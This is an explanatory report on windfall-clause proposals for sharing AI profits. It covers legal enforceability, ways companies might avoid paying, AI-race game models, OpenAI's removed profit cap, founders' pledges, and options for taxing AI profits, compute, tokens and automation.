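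The argument can still be made if the clause's cost is measured as a share of the windfall profits the company expects, which is about 10% in every cell of the table. A company with a 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from the tenth year onwards has expected windfall profits worth $2.1 trillion today, of which the clause would take the $207 billion. A likelier windfall raises the cost in dollars, but the share given away stays near the limit that Delaware courts use as a guide. Directors would then have to show that goodwill, easier recruitment or a lower risk of hostile laws was worth a tenth of the windfall, which is harder than showing that the clause costs next to nothing.

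Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, which gives them more freedom to sign a windfall clause than directors of an ordinary corporation such as Nvidia have. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are both public benefit corporations.

Shareholders who want to challenge a company's decision to sign a windfall clause generally have three years to sue in Delaware, starting when the company makes the contract. Later payments under the contract do not restart the limit, so by the time a windfall arrived, it would probably be too late to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect courts to hold the company to its promise, although no court has yet ruled on a promise of this kind. US law traditionally favours enforcing pledges to charities, and the claim is stronger if the distributor promises something in return,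 such as publicising the gifts, or spends money in reliance on the pledge.

### How a company could avoid paying

The simplest way for a company to escape the clause would be to book the profit in a subsidiary that had not signed. The clause can prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits. A company also could not avoid the windfall payment by first paying out its money as dividends, because the law allows dividends only from what is left after debts, and a binding windfall payment is a debt.

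Shareholders would also gain little if the company sold its AI business to a buyer outside the clause. Suppose the business is worth $3 trillion, and a third of that would remain for shareholders after windfall payments. An outside buyer might pay the full $3 trillion, but the sale price would count as the seller's profit, and the clause would apply to it. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the business was worth to the seller. This reasoning applies to assets the company owns, such as models and data centres, but not to researchers who resign and start a new company that has not signed the clause.

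Breaking up the company would be a more effective way to reduce the payment. In the 2026 world economy, a single company with profits of 9% of world output, or $11.1 trillion, would owe about $2 trillion. If it split into ten independent companies, each with profits of 0.9% of world output, and gave their shares to its existing shareholders, the ten would owe $99 billion in total. The owners and the total profit would be the same, but the payment would fall by 95%. The contract could count the successors' profits together, though it would need a rule for when they had become separate businesses. If a break-up creates real competition, the lower payment may be justified, since the clause is aimed at extreme concentration.

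A company could also reduce what it owes by shifting profit between years. If it earned $2.4 trillion in one year and nothing in the next, it would owe $244 billion. If it spread the same profit evenly over both years, it would owe only $21.5 billion in total. Accounting rules limit how far a company can shift income, but long contracts leave room for judgement about when to record it. Basing the obligation on average profits over several years would remove most of the advantage.

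Companies could also reduce their windfall payments by spending the profit. Accounting rules deduct research spending from profit immediately, so in the 20% bracket each extra dollar of research saves the company 20 cents in windfall payments. A clause meant to share the gains from AI would therefore make it cheaper to race ahead in AI research. Pay reduces windfall payments in the same way, and O'Keefe thinks a more likely failure is that companies will come to be run for the benefit of insiders, with little left as profit.

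Investors may prefer companies that have not signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting signatories issue new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. This remedy could also reduce what the clause collects. If the new shares were wholly exempt, a start-up could sign when it had 100 shares and later sell 900 more to investors. The clause would then apply to only a tenth of the profit, and the $488 billion in the 2060 example would shrink to $49 billion. Paying the distributor in shares instead of cash would not make signatories more attractive to investors, because it takes the same value from the other shareholders.

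### Who chooses the beneficiaries

Before a company can commit to the clause, there must be a distributor for it to sign the contract with. O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to spend the money effectively, answer for its decisions, seem legitimate to the public and be acceptable to companies. They suggest allowing companies some influence over the spending to win their support. This conflicts with one purpose of the clause, which is to stop a few powerful people from deciding how to use the gains from AI. Delaware law would not prevent this, because its courts have let managers direct gifts to their favourite charities.

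A case from the 1940s shows how badly a company's own choice can serve the people concerned. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo while the United States was building the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government the equivalent of $22 million to $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare in the colony. The governor refused the money to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits, and the Congolese had no say in either decision.

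The 2020 report sketches three possible distributors. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would have experts from different countries make grants to the projects that do the most good for the money. To prevent corruption, managers could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own country, and an outside body would have a contractual right to sue them for misusing funds. An AI for Good Fund would pay specialised teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. It could accept help from the company instead of cash. This help might be useful, but the arrangement would let the company decide how much its contribution was worth.

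The third sketch, a Windfall Trust (not the organisation of that name that publishes the policy atlas), would make every living person an equal beneficiary. This is the simplest rule to defend, since nobody has to choose between causes or countries. But it spreads the money thinly, and the $488 billion in the 2060 example would give each of about 10 billion people only $49 a year. The same sum would give the poorest billion $488 each. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite research by the charity evaluator GiveWell that found some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, more cost-effective than giving cash. But people in richer countries who had lost their jobs to AI might ask why they received nothing. The fund could guarantee each country a minimum, though it would then do less good overall.

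Members of the public could elect some of the decision-makers, or governments could appoint them through an international body. Appointment by governments would give a say to states that many of their own citizens do not trust. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice open, but argue that people should negotiate it while the payments are small and nobody has much to lose. Nvidia's payment on its 2026 profits would be $1.9 billion, or about 23 cents per person worldwide. That is too little to hand out in cash, but enough to run a fund for several years and see whom its decisions favour.

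## Whether companies would sign a windfall clause and keep it

O'Keefe and colleagues expect goodwill to be the main reason for signing. A signatory would immediately become more attractive to employees and the public, while any large payments would come much later. Signing might also head off a harsher tax. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add that companies might sign because a clause could make the race to build powerful AI less dangerous for them.

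### The race model

Their argument extends a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which *n* teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

$$\text{score} = c - s$$

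and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels have no effect, because only the first AI counts.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

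Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

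$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

so this is the level the leader chooses. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. A leader that is ahead by *e* or more can afford total safety.

Averaging over all possible leads gives the overall risk of disaster. When μ is at least as large as *e*, it is

$$D = 1-\frac{\mu^{n+1}-(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{(n+1)\,e\,\mu^{n}}$$

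For two teams with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 0.23. With five teams it rises to 0.45, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. A lower maximum capability also raises the risk, because skimping on precautions then matters more relative to skill.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, the risk is 0.19 if each team knows only its own capability, and zero if neither knows even that. A team has a reason to cut safety when it sees a rival close behind, but gains little from a small cut when it can't tell whether it is ahead or behind. Policies that make developers publish what their models can do could therefore make the race more dangerous, although the same disclosures may help buyers and regulators.

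### What a pledge changes

Bova and colleagues let the winner give away a share τ of the prize. They also introduce donation enmity, written *e* with the subscript *wc*, which measures how bad a firm considers the donation relative to disaster. At 0, a firm values the donated money as much as money it keeps. At 1, it puts no value on the donation at all. If the race ends safely, the payoffs are

$$\text{winner: } 1-\tau e_{wc} \qquad\qquad \text{loser: } (1-\tau)(1-e)+\tau(1-e_{wc})$$

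The winner's payoff exceeds the loser's by (1 − τ)*e*, compared with *e* when there is no clause. Both benefit equally from the donated part, so they compete only for the rest. The firms behave as if their enmity had fallen to

$$e' = \frac{(1-\tau)\,e}{1-\tau e_{wc}}$$

and putting this value in place of *e* in the earlier formulas gives the leader's safety and the risk of disaster. If the winner gives away everything, losing is as good as winning and nobody has a reason to cut safety.

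Whether firms would accept a full pledge depends on what they expect without one. In the two-firm example, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.77. Each firm's expected payoff is therefore

$$0.77 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5) \approx 0.58$$

Under a full pledge there is no disaster, and each firm's payoff is 1 minus its donation enmity, which is how bad it considers the donation relative to disaster. Both firms are better off with the pledge if each considers the donation at most about 42% as bad as disaster.

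With five firms, the expected payoff without a clause is only 0.33, so they would accept a full pledge at a donation enmity of up to 0.67. That is higher than their enmity towards one another, which means they would sign even if they preferred a rival's victory to the donation, because the race is so likely to end badly. Bova and colleagues stress that firms gain more from a clause when the competition is more dangerous.

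Smaller pledges do much less. The table applies their formulas to the two-firm example with a donation enmity of 0.4.

| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 10% | 21.6% | 0.576 |
| 50% | 14.8% | 0.575 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.600 |

O'Keefe and colleagues' suggested brackets would take just under 10% of the profit in their 2060 example. A clause of that size hardly changes the race and leaves the firms slightly worse off. In this example, the firms gain only if they pledge more than roughly 65%, far above the 10% of income that Delaware courts use as a guide to reasonable gifts. A clause that directors can easily defend may therefore do nothing for safety.

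### Signing once the leader is known

Firms might instead negotiate late, when everyone knows who is ahead. If the leader's safety without a clause is *s*, the smallest pledge that brings it to total safety is

$$\tau = \frac{1-s}{1-e_{wc}\,s}$$

A leader with a safety level of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4 gives away 62.5% of the prize (0.5 divided by 0.8). Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because it no longer has an even chance of losing everything. If the firms' enmity is 0.5, the second firm's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.56.

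Bova and colleagues conclude that firms which signed early would have no reason to leave once they learned their positions. Their formulas support this only when the race is close. In the two-firm example, the leader is far enough ahead to be totally safe without any clause in 56% of cases, so a pledge would cost it money and bring no benefit. An early full pledge gives the leader a payoff of 0.6, so it would prefer no clause whenever its safety without one would exceed 0.6, which happens 72% of the time.

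Signing early, like buying insurance, can be a good deal for every firm at the time, even if the eventual leader later regrets it. The model gives firms a reason to sign, but only an enforceable contract would make most leaders keep the promise.

### Assumptions about disasters, donations and windfalls

The model assumes that a disaster leaves every firm with nothing, but many of the harms that markets neglect fall on strangers, and the company that caused them survives. Suppose the leader in the late example would keep 60% of the prize's value even after a disaster. At a safety level of 0.5, its expected payoff without a clause would be 0.8, more than the 0.75 it would get by signing, even if the pledge still brought total safety. The safety motive for signing is therefore strongest for catastrophes that would ruin the developer too, and weak for most other externalities.

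Bova and colleagues also use a single donation enmity for all firms, which is reasonable if an independent fund spends the money on causes everyone values. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, expects management to end up directing the money instead. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company controls 10% of its profits. If half the profits go to charities the executive chooses, the executive controls 5% as personal wealth and 50% as donations. This makes winning more attractive to the executive and losing worse for rivals with different politics.

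In the model, suppose the winner values its own donations as much as profit, while its rivals consider them 0.7 times as bad as disaster. A full pledge then raises the effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.7 and the risk of disaster from 23% to 31%. To prevent this, Larks proposes that all firms name the same beneficiaries in advance, such as every person in equal shares. In all three of O'Keefe and colleagues' sketches, the company would pay the money to an outside distributor, which would also prevent the problem as long as the company did not control the distributor or have much influence over its spending.

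The argument also assumes that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster. Nvidia has already crossed the lowest payment threshold by selling chips, and it can earn more without winning the race or running the most dangerous models. A pledge would cost it money without making its own behaviour any safer, and the same is true of a developer that earns a fortune from fairly safe products. Such firms would need another motive to sign, such as goodwill or fear of a tax.

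### Investors and assurance contracts

The results also require every firm to sign. Suppose only one of the two firms makes a full pledge, and both have a donation enmity of 0.4. If the race ends safely, the payoffs are:

| | Signatory's payoff | Other firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Signatory wins** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Other firm wins** | 0.5 | 1 |

A firm that doesn't sign gives up nothing and still benefits from what its rival gives away, so each firm would prefer that only its rival sign.

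Investors make this worse, because someone who buys shares only for the return puts no value on the donation. If a company's entire value rested on a windfall and a clause took 10% of it, investors would pay about 10% less for the shares. The race model treats each firm's capability as fixed, but developers need investors' money to buy chips, and a signatory that raised less would fall behind. Investors would also most want to avoid the pledges large enough to calm the race. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signatories could lose out to less public-spirited rivals, and say that a clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates such incentives.

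Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, a promise that takes effect only if enough others make it too. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, charging backers only once a project reaches its target. If the clause binds nobody until every competitor has signed, a firm that signs early doesn't risk being the only one to pay. Signing is rational for each firm as long as it would be better off with a clause that binds everyone than with no clause at all. Investors also can't move their money to a rival developer without a clause.

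If an assurance contract takes effect only once every developer has signed, a single firm can block it. A developer could refuse to sign because it expects to win or wants a concession. Dozens of companies develop language models, some in countries whose governments might forbid participation. The contract could instead take effect once, say, the five largest developers had signed, but developers that had not signed would keep their advantage with investors. The contract would also have to cover companies that do not exist yet.

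The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version in 1998, in which an organiser promises a small payment to everyone who signs if too few others do. Signing is then the better choice even for a firm that expects the plan to fail. A foundation could make such an offer to AI companies, although a few million dollars would not persuade a company worth hundreds of billions.

Waiting for the last signature is risky, because the promise becomes more expensive as a windfall gets closer. If the last company took ten years to decide, the others might lose interest. Developers negotiating a joint clause would also need antitrust advice, though a shared promise to donate profits restricts competition less directly than an agreement to slow AI development.

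### Enforcing the promise

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2020 note that a company owing hundreds of billions of dollars under a windfall clause would have an enormous incentive to look for loopholes. Cullen O'Keefe posted the note in 2022 as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. If a clause took $10 trillion of a company's $11 trillion annual profit, the company could rationally spend almost $10 trillion to escape the clause for one year. The people drafting the clause today might have $10 million, a millionth as much. In the most lopsided case Leike discusses, McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two campaigners for libel who had about £30,000, a ratio below 1,000 to 1.

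One reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, because money can't create a good legal argument where none exists. The beneficiaries also have trillions to gain and could borrow to pay for lawyers. Under the suggested brackets, escaping the clause would save the company about $2 trillion, not $10 trillion. O'Keefe recommends naming a single recipient with a clear right to sue, requiring the company to pay the recipient's legal costs, and turning the promise into a financial security with standard protections for creditors. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that none of this would be enough against a company with the power to bribe or threaten judges and legislators.

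*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's discussion of English law, describes a subtler weakness. Courts usually award damages for a broken promise, based on the loss at the time of the breach. If a company breaks the contract before the windfall arrives, for example by selling its technology to an outsider, a judge has to estimate how likely the windfall was.

Suppose the clause would cost the company $200 billion if a windfall came, and the company privately puts the chance at 10%. Keeping the promise has an expected cost of $20 billion. If a sceptical judge puts the chance at 0.1%, the damages for breaking it are $200 million. If the judge considers the windfall "remote speculation", the damages are zero. In either case, the company would expect to lose less by breaking the promise than by keeping it.

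A court can also order a company to keep its promise, but English judges generally refuse if money would be adequate compensation or if the recipient gave nothing in return. They may also refuse if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent buyer. The essay therefore recommends that the distributor give something in return and that the company promise a special class of shares, which a court is more likely to treat as irreplaceable. It suggests that a panel of experts estimate the chance of a windfall, though the company would want sceptics on the panel.

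It also suggests that both sides declare in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation. This would help the distributor claim damages if the company broke its promise, but it would undermine the directors' main defence against their shareholders, which is that the promise costs little because a windfall is so unlikely.

### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

No company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, a reference entry last edited in May 2025, still calls the clause a proposal and names no signatory. The closest commitment was OpenAI's limit on what its investors could earn.

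OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it set up a company, under the nonprofit's control, to raise the billions of dollars it needed for computing power. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and everything above that would belong to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment came to be worth $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $4 billion. OpenAI (2019) negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected to set lower ones in later rounds. It also said it would merge with another project that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that left too little time for safety.

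The cap did not deter Microsoft, which invested $1 billion a few months later and eventually committed about $13 billion. This is some evidence that investors will not shun signatories, at least while the cap is far from being reached and the company has few comparable rivals.

OpenAI's profit cap became weaker as the company became more valuable. According to press reports collected in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. An investment still below such a cap could grow by 20% a year forever without reaching it.

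Investors then pressed OpenAI to change its structure. SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $30 billion, but it could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Sam Altman wrote to employees in May that capped profits had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition for capital had made a public-spirited limit on profit too expensive to keep, which is close to what O'Keefe and colleagues feared.

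OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, becoming a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. Microsoft received 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company's board and received about 26%, which Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued at about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

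The nonprofit had given up a claim that would pay out only if the company was extremely successful, in return for a share of whatever success it had. The table compares the two, assuming for illustration that the caps would have let investors and employees keep a combined $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything. The true total is not public. The last column leaves out the warrant.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
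|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these figures, the nonprofit is better off with shares if the company is worth less than $1.35 trillion, but worse off above that, which is the situation a windfall clause is meant for. The warrant would make up part of the loss, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, pointed out that OpenAI had promised "significant" additional equity without saying how much. Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profit in a company worth well over $500 billion, and gave them up for far less than they were worth. The main counterargument is that OpenAI could raise much more money without the cap, and a quarter of a company that keeps up with its rivals may be worth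 more than the excess profits of one that falls behind.

OpenAI could not make the change alone. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, negotiated with the company for more than a year. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that they obtained safety commitments, including a power for the nonprofit to veto new models. If no officials had been able to go to court for the charity, it might have received less. A windfall clause would need a distributor at least as independent as these officials, because the company will be able to offer it an attractive deal just when the promise begins to matter.

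The exchange has already made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States. A tax filing valued its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its percentage stake in OpenAI could shrink if the company issues new shares, perhaps including the 5% stake for the US government that Deutscher (2026) mentions in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*.

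Spending has been much slower. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. US law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is not a private foundation. A slow start is understandable, since the Foundation received its stake only in October 2025, had few staff, and cannot sell shares in an unlisted company quickly. At the restructuring it committed $25 billion to its first programmes, with no fixed date for spending it.

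### Promises by founders

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that all seven of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their personal wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match those donations.

Unlike a windfall clause, a pledge of wealth doesn't depend on the company's profits. An Anthropic founder with $10 billion in shares would give away $8 billion even if the company made a loss. However, the pledge covers only the founders' shares. Most of the company belongs to other shareholders, including large technology companies and investment funds, which have made no such pledge.

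The founders' pledge also appears to have little legal force. Amodei's essay gave no deadline, named no recipient and reported no payments. A charity can sometimes sue over a broken pledge made to it, but nobody can sue over a general promise to give. Some employees, by contrast, have irrevocably transferred shares to a charity. When the founders announced their pledge, most of their wealth was in shares of a private company, so the first real test of the pledge comes when they can sell those shares freely.

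The best-known precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Signatories promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills, but this is a moral commitment with no legal force. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning US think tank, examined the American signatories' giving. It found that 32 of the 57 who joined in 2010 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had almost quadrupled. Only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away enough to fulfil the pledge. Of 22 signatories who had died, eight had fulfilled it.

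This record is less damning than it looks, because signatories who are still alive have time to keep their promise. Some gave away large sums, but their investments grew faster than they gave. The institute relied on public records, which miss anonymous gifts and some bequests. The figures for signatories who died are harder to excuse, since they had run out of time. Most of the money the original signatories gave also went to private foundations, which may take decades to spend it.

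It can be equally hard to tell what companies have promised. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, the 50 largest US public companies pledged about $50 billion for racial equality. The Washington Post reported in August 2021 that more than 90% of it consisted of loans and investments from which the companies could profit. Only $4.2 billion was for grants, and companies confirmed paying out about $1.7 billion. Most of the pledges were only a year old by then and many ran for longer, so the figures are better evidence of what companies meant by their pledges than of how many broke them.

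People keep such promises more reliably when they have less opportunity to change their minds. The charity Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to sign a binding contract to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies. Chuck Feeney went further in 1984 by secretly transferring his share of the retailer Duty Free Shoppers to a foundation, decades before he signed the Giving Pledge. The foundation gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020. Of the 22 Giving Pledge signatories who have died, only Feeney gave away his whole fortune while alive.

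## Taxes on AI profits, use and computing power

A government can tax companies that would never sign a windfall clause, and it can start long before their profits reach 0.1% of world output. Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harm, to share its gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for oversight. A tax designed for one purpose may serve the others badly. If a tax on data centres' water use halves that use, it reduces the harm but also halves its revenue, so a regulator that relied on the money would have to lay off inspectors. A general tax on profits raises more but gives companies no reason to save water.

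Oversight needs the least money. In the 2026 financial year, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at NIST, the US standards agency, including up to $10 million for its centre that tests advanced models. Tobacco companies already pay fees that help fund their federal regulator, and AI companies could do the same. But Faivre and Cen would not tax every harm. A charge for discriminatory hiring software, for instance, would imply that a company may discriminate as long as it pays.

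### How taxes on harm and on rent affect prices

In this example, many data centres compete to rent out computing time, and each hour does $2 of harm to their neighbours. The first hour is worth $10 to buyers and costs $2 to supply. With every further million hours, the value of another hour falls by $1 and its cost rises by $1.

| | No tax | Tax of $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hours rented | 4 million | 3 million |
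| Price buyers pay | $6 | $7 |
| Amount sellers keep | $6 | $5 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | $6 million |
| Harm to neighbours | $8 million | $6 million |

The tax prevents the fourth million hours, which would have gained buyers and sellers $1 million but done $2 million of harm. In this example, buyers and sellers each bear half of the tax, whichever of them sends the money to the government. If buyers could easily switch to foreign data centres, sellers would bear nearly all of it.

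A tax on pure rent need not change the price. The monopolist in the earlier example of utility-style rules charged $6 per task and made $9 billion more than it needed to stay in business. A 50% tax on that profit would leave it with $4.5 billion. If it charged $5 or $7 instead, it would keep only $4 billion, so it would still charge $6. But a tax of $2 per task would raise the price to $7 and reduce sales, which are already too low.

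To preserve the reward for taking risks, however, a tax on rent has to treat losses the same way as gains. Korinek and Lockwood call this difficult in practice in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a primer for economists and policymakers. For example, a project that costs $7 billion and has an even chance of bringing in $16 billion or nothing has an expected profit of $1 billion. If the government takes half the profit when the project succeeds but refunds nothing when it fails, the developer expects to lose $1.25 billion and drops the project. If the government also refunds half of any loss, the developer expects to gain $0.5 billion and goes ahead. Governments seldom refund losses in cash. They usually let a company deduct them from later profits, which doesn't help a company that never makes any.

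### What governments could tax

| Tax base | What officials measure | Who is likely to pay in the end | How companies or people avoid it | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate profit | Revenue minus permitted costs | Shareholders, and partly workers and customers | Booking profits abroad | Investment, unless a normal return is exempt |
| Excess profit | Profit above a set return or past average | Mainly shareholders | Moving income between years | Risky projects, if losses bring no refund |
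| Capital gains | Rise in an asset's value when its owner sells | Shareholders | Not selling | Decisions about when to sell |
| Consumption | Sales to final customers | Consumers, including those living on savings | Unreported sales | The choice between buying a service and doing the work at home |
| Compute | Chips owned, or hours of chip time | AI companies and their customers | Moving data centres | Investment in data centres |
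| Tokens | Units of text a model processes | Users of AI | Running models in-house | Helpful as well as harmful uses |
| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours | Data-centre operators and their customers | Moving to another state or country | All computing, not only AI |
| Automated labour | Jobs that machines take over | Firms that automate, and their customers | Outsourcing, or never hiring | Useful automation |

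Workers can bear part of a tax on profits. In a 2018 study of local business taxes in Germany, Clemens Fuest and colleagues estimated that workers bore about half the burden through lower wages. Workers would probably bear less of a tax that fell only on economic rent, since such a tax would not discourage investment.

Founders who have become rich from AI shares would pay a higher capital gains tax only when they sell. They can borrow against their shares instead, and US law cancels the tax on any gains they have not realised when they die. Many other shareholders would owe nothing. Steven Rosenthal and Lydia Austin estimated in 2016 that taxable accounts held only about a quarter of US corporate stock, and that retirement accounts and foreign investors held much of the rest.

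Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when people buy AI services for personal use. If a bakery had to pay tax on the AI that does its accounts, it might go back to a more expensive method, and the price of bread would rise. Value-added taxes (VAT) avoid this by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their supplies. But exempting businesses would defeat the purpose of a tax meant to discourage companies from replacing workers. Taxing businesses' tokens, however, would also penalise software that helps workers do their jobs better.

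Developers could reduce what they owe under a fixed charge per token by switching to longer tokens, since they decide how their models divide text. The charge would also become a larger share of the price as prices fell. If prices for economy models kept falling at their recent pace, a charge equal to 5% of the price today would equal about a third of the price in three years. A tax set as a percentage of the sale price would solve both problems but miss companies that run their own models.

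A sales tax on rented compute has the same gap, because large firms can build their own data centres. A charge on every hour of chip time would close it. Korinek and Lockwood regard such a charge as a tax on ordinary capital, which discourages investment, and would use it to raise revenue only if consumption taxes could not raise enough. They look more favourably on taxing chip makers' economic rents.

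Any tax that applies only to AI also needs a definition of AI. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing companies that advertise an "AI product". This would discourage exaggerated claims about AI, but a company could avoid the tax by changing its advertisements.

### As labour's share of income falls

Rich countries now raise most of their revenue from wages. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of the economy's output:

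$$\frac{R_{\max}}{Y}=\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is labour's share, and ε measures how much people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. The table uses an ε of 0.5.

| Labour's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
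| 10% | 95% | 10% |

All US taxes currently raise about 25% of output. If labour's share of output fell to 30%, a tax on wages alone could barely match that, even at a rate of 87%. Output might be far larger by then, so revenue could still grow in dollars, but more people would also need support.

As long as people consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. A 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages and on the wealth people already have. Rich owners pay it whenever they spend, and unlike a tax on returns, it does not make saving less worthwhile. If the government pays out the revenue in equal sums, poor households gain more than they lose. But a sudden increase would hurt pensioners who have already paid income tax on their savings.

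Consumption taxes would fail if a few owners, or AI systems, reinvested nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly, balancing people's consumption today against growth that could be taxed later. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. The tax applies to the whole stock of capital rather than to profits. If the stock grew by 20% a year before tax, a 4% tax would take almost a quarter of the growth. A more common assumption about how people value extra consumption raises the rate to 11%, which would take nearly two-thirds of the growth. These figures are for a hypothetical economy in which AI owns all the capital, so they are not a guide to tax rates in 2026.

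### Taxing automation

Workers who lose their jobs also buy less, which reduces other companies' sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that this makes layoffs an externality. In an example using one set of the paper's parameters, seven identical firms pay $100,000 a year for each job, which AI could do for $30,000. Laid-off workers recover only 30% of their income, and would have spent half of the missing $70,000 on the firms' products. Each automated job therefore costs the seven firms $35,000 in sales. The firm that automates loses only $5,000 of this, and its rivals lose the other $30,000.

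Fitting AI into the business costs nothing for the easiest job and $100,000 for the hardest, with the others evenly spread between.

| | Each firm decides alone | The firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per job, after the lost sales they take into account | $65,000 | $35,000 |
| Jobs automated | 65% | 35% |
| Extra profit, averaged over all jobs | $1,625 | $6,125 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so firms would break a promise to automate less. A tax of $30,000 per automated job would make them automate 35% of jobs. A tax on profits would not change their decision, because the choice that earns the most before a 30% tax also earns the most after it. A universal basic income would not change it either, because it would increase a firm's sales by the same amount whatever the firm decided. Retraining would help, since workers who regain their income keep spending. If they moved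 into better-paid jobs, automation would benefit other firms, and the right policy would be to subsidize it.

The example assumes that the firms' owners spend none of the money saved on wages at those firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that such spending narrows the gap between what firms choose separately and what they would choose jointly, but usually doesn't close it. Their analysis covers only one industry, however. Owners' spending in other industries creates jobs there, and a central bank can respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates.

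It is also questionable how much of the loss is a loss to society. In the basic version of the model, automation leaves output unchanged, so when spending falls, customers get the same goods at lower prices. If firms jointly limited automation, they would earn more partly by keeping prices up, as a cartel does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count workers' incomes and firms' profits but not what customers save.

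They do not claim to have found the problem in practice. Its sign would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, which they acknowledge would require more displacement than has happened so far. They also accept that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

A tax on automated jobs would also be hard to administer. An established bank that replaces 1,000 clerks would owe tax, but a new bank that never hired any might not. Marwala (2018) argued in *On Robot Revolution and Taxation* that nobody can say clearly what a robot is and that a robot tax amounts to a higher corporate tax.

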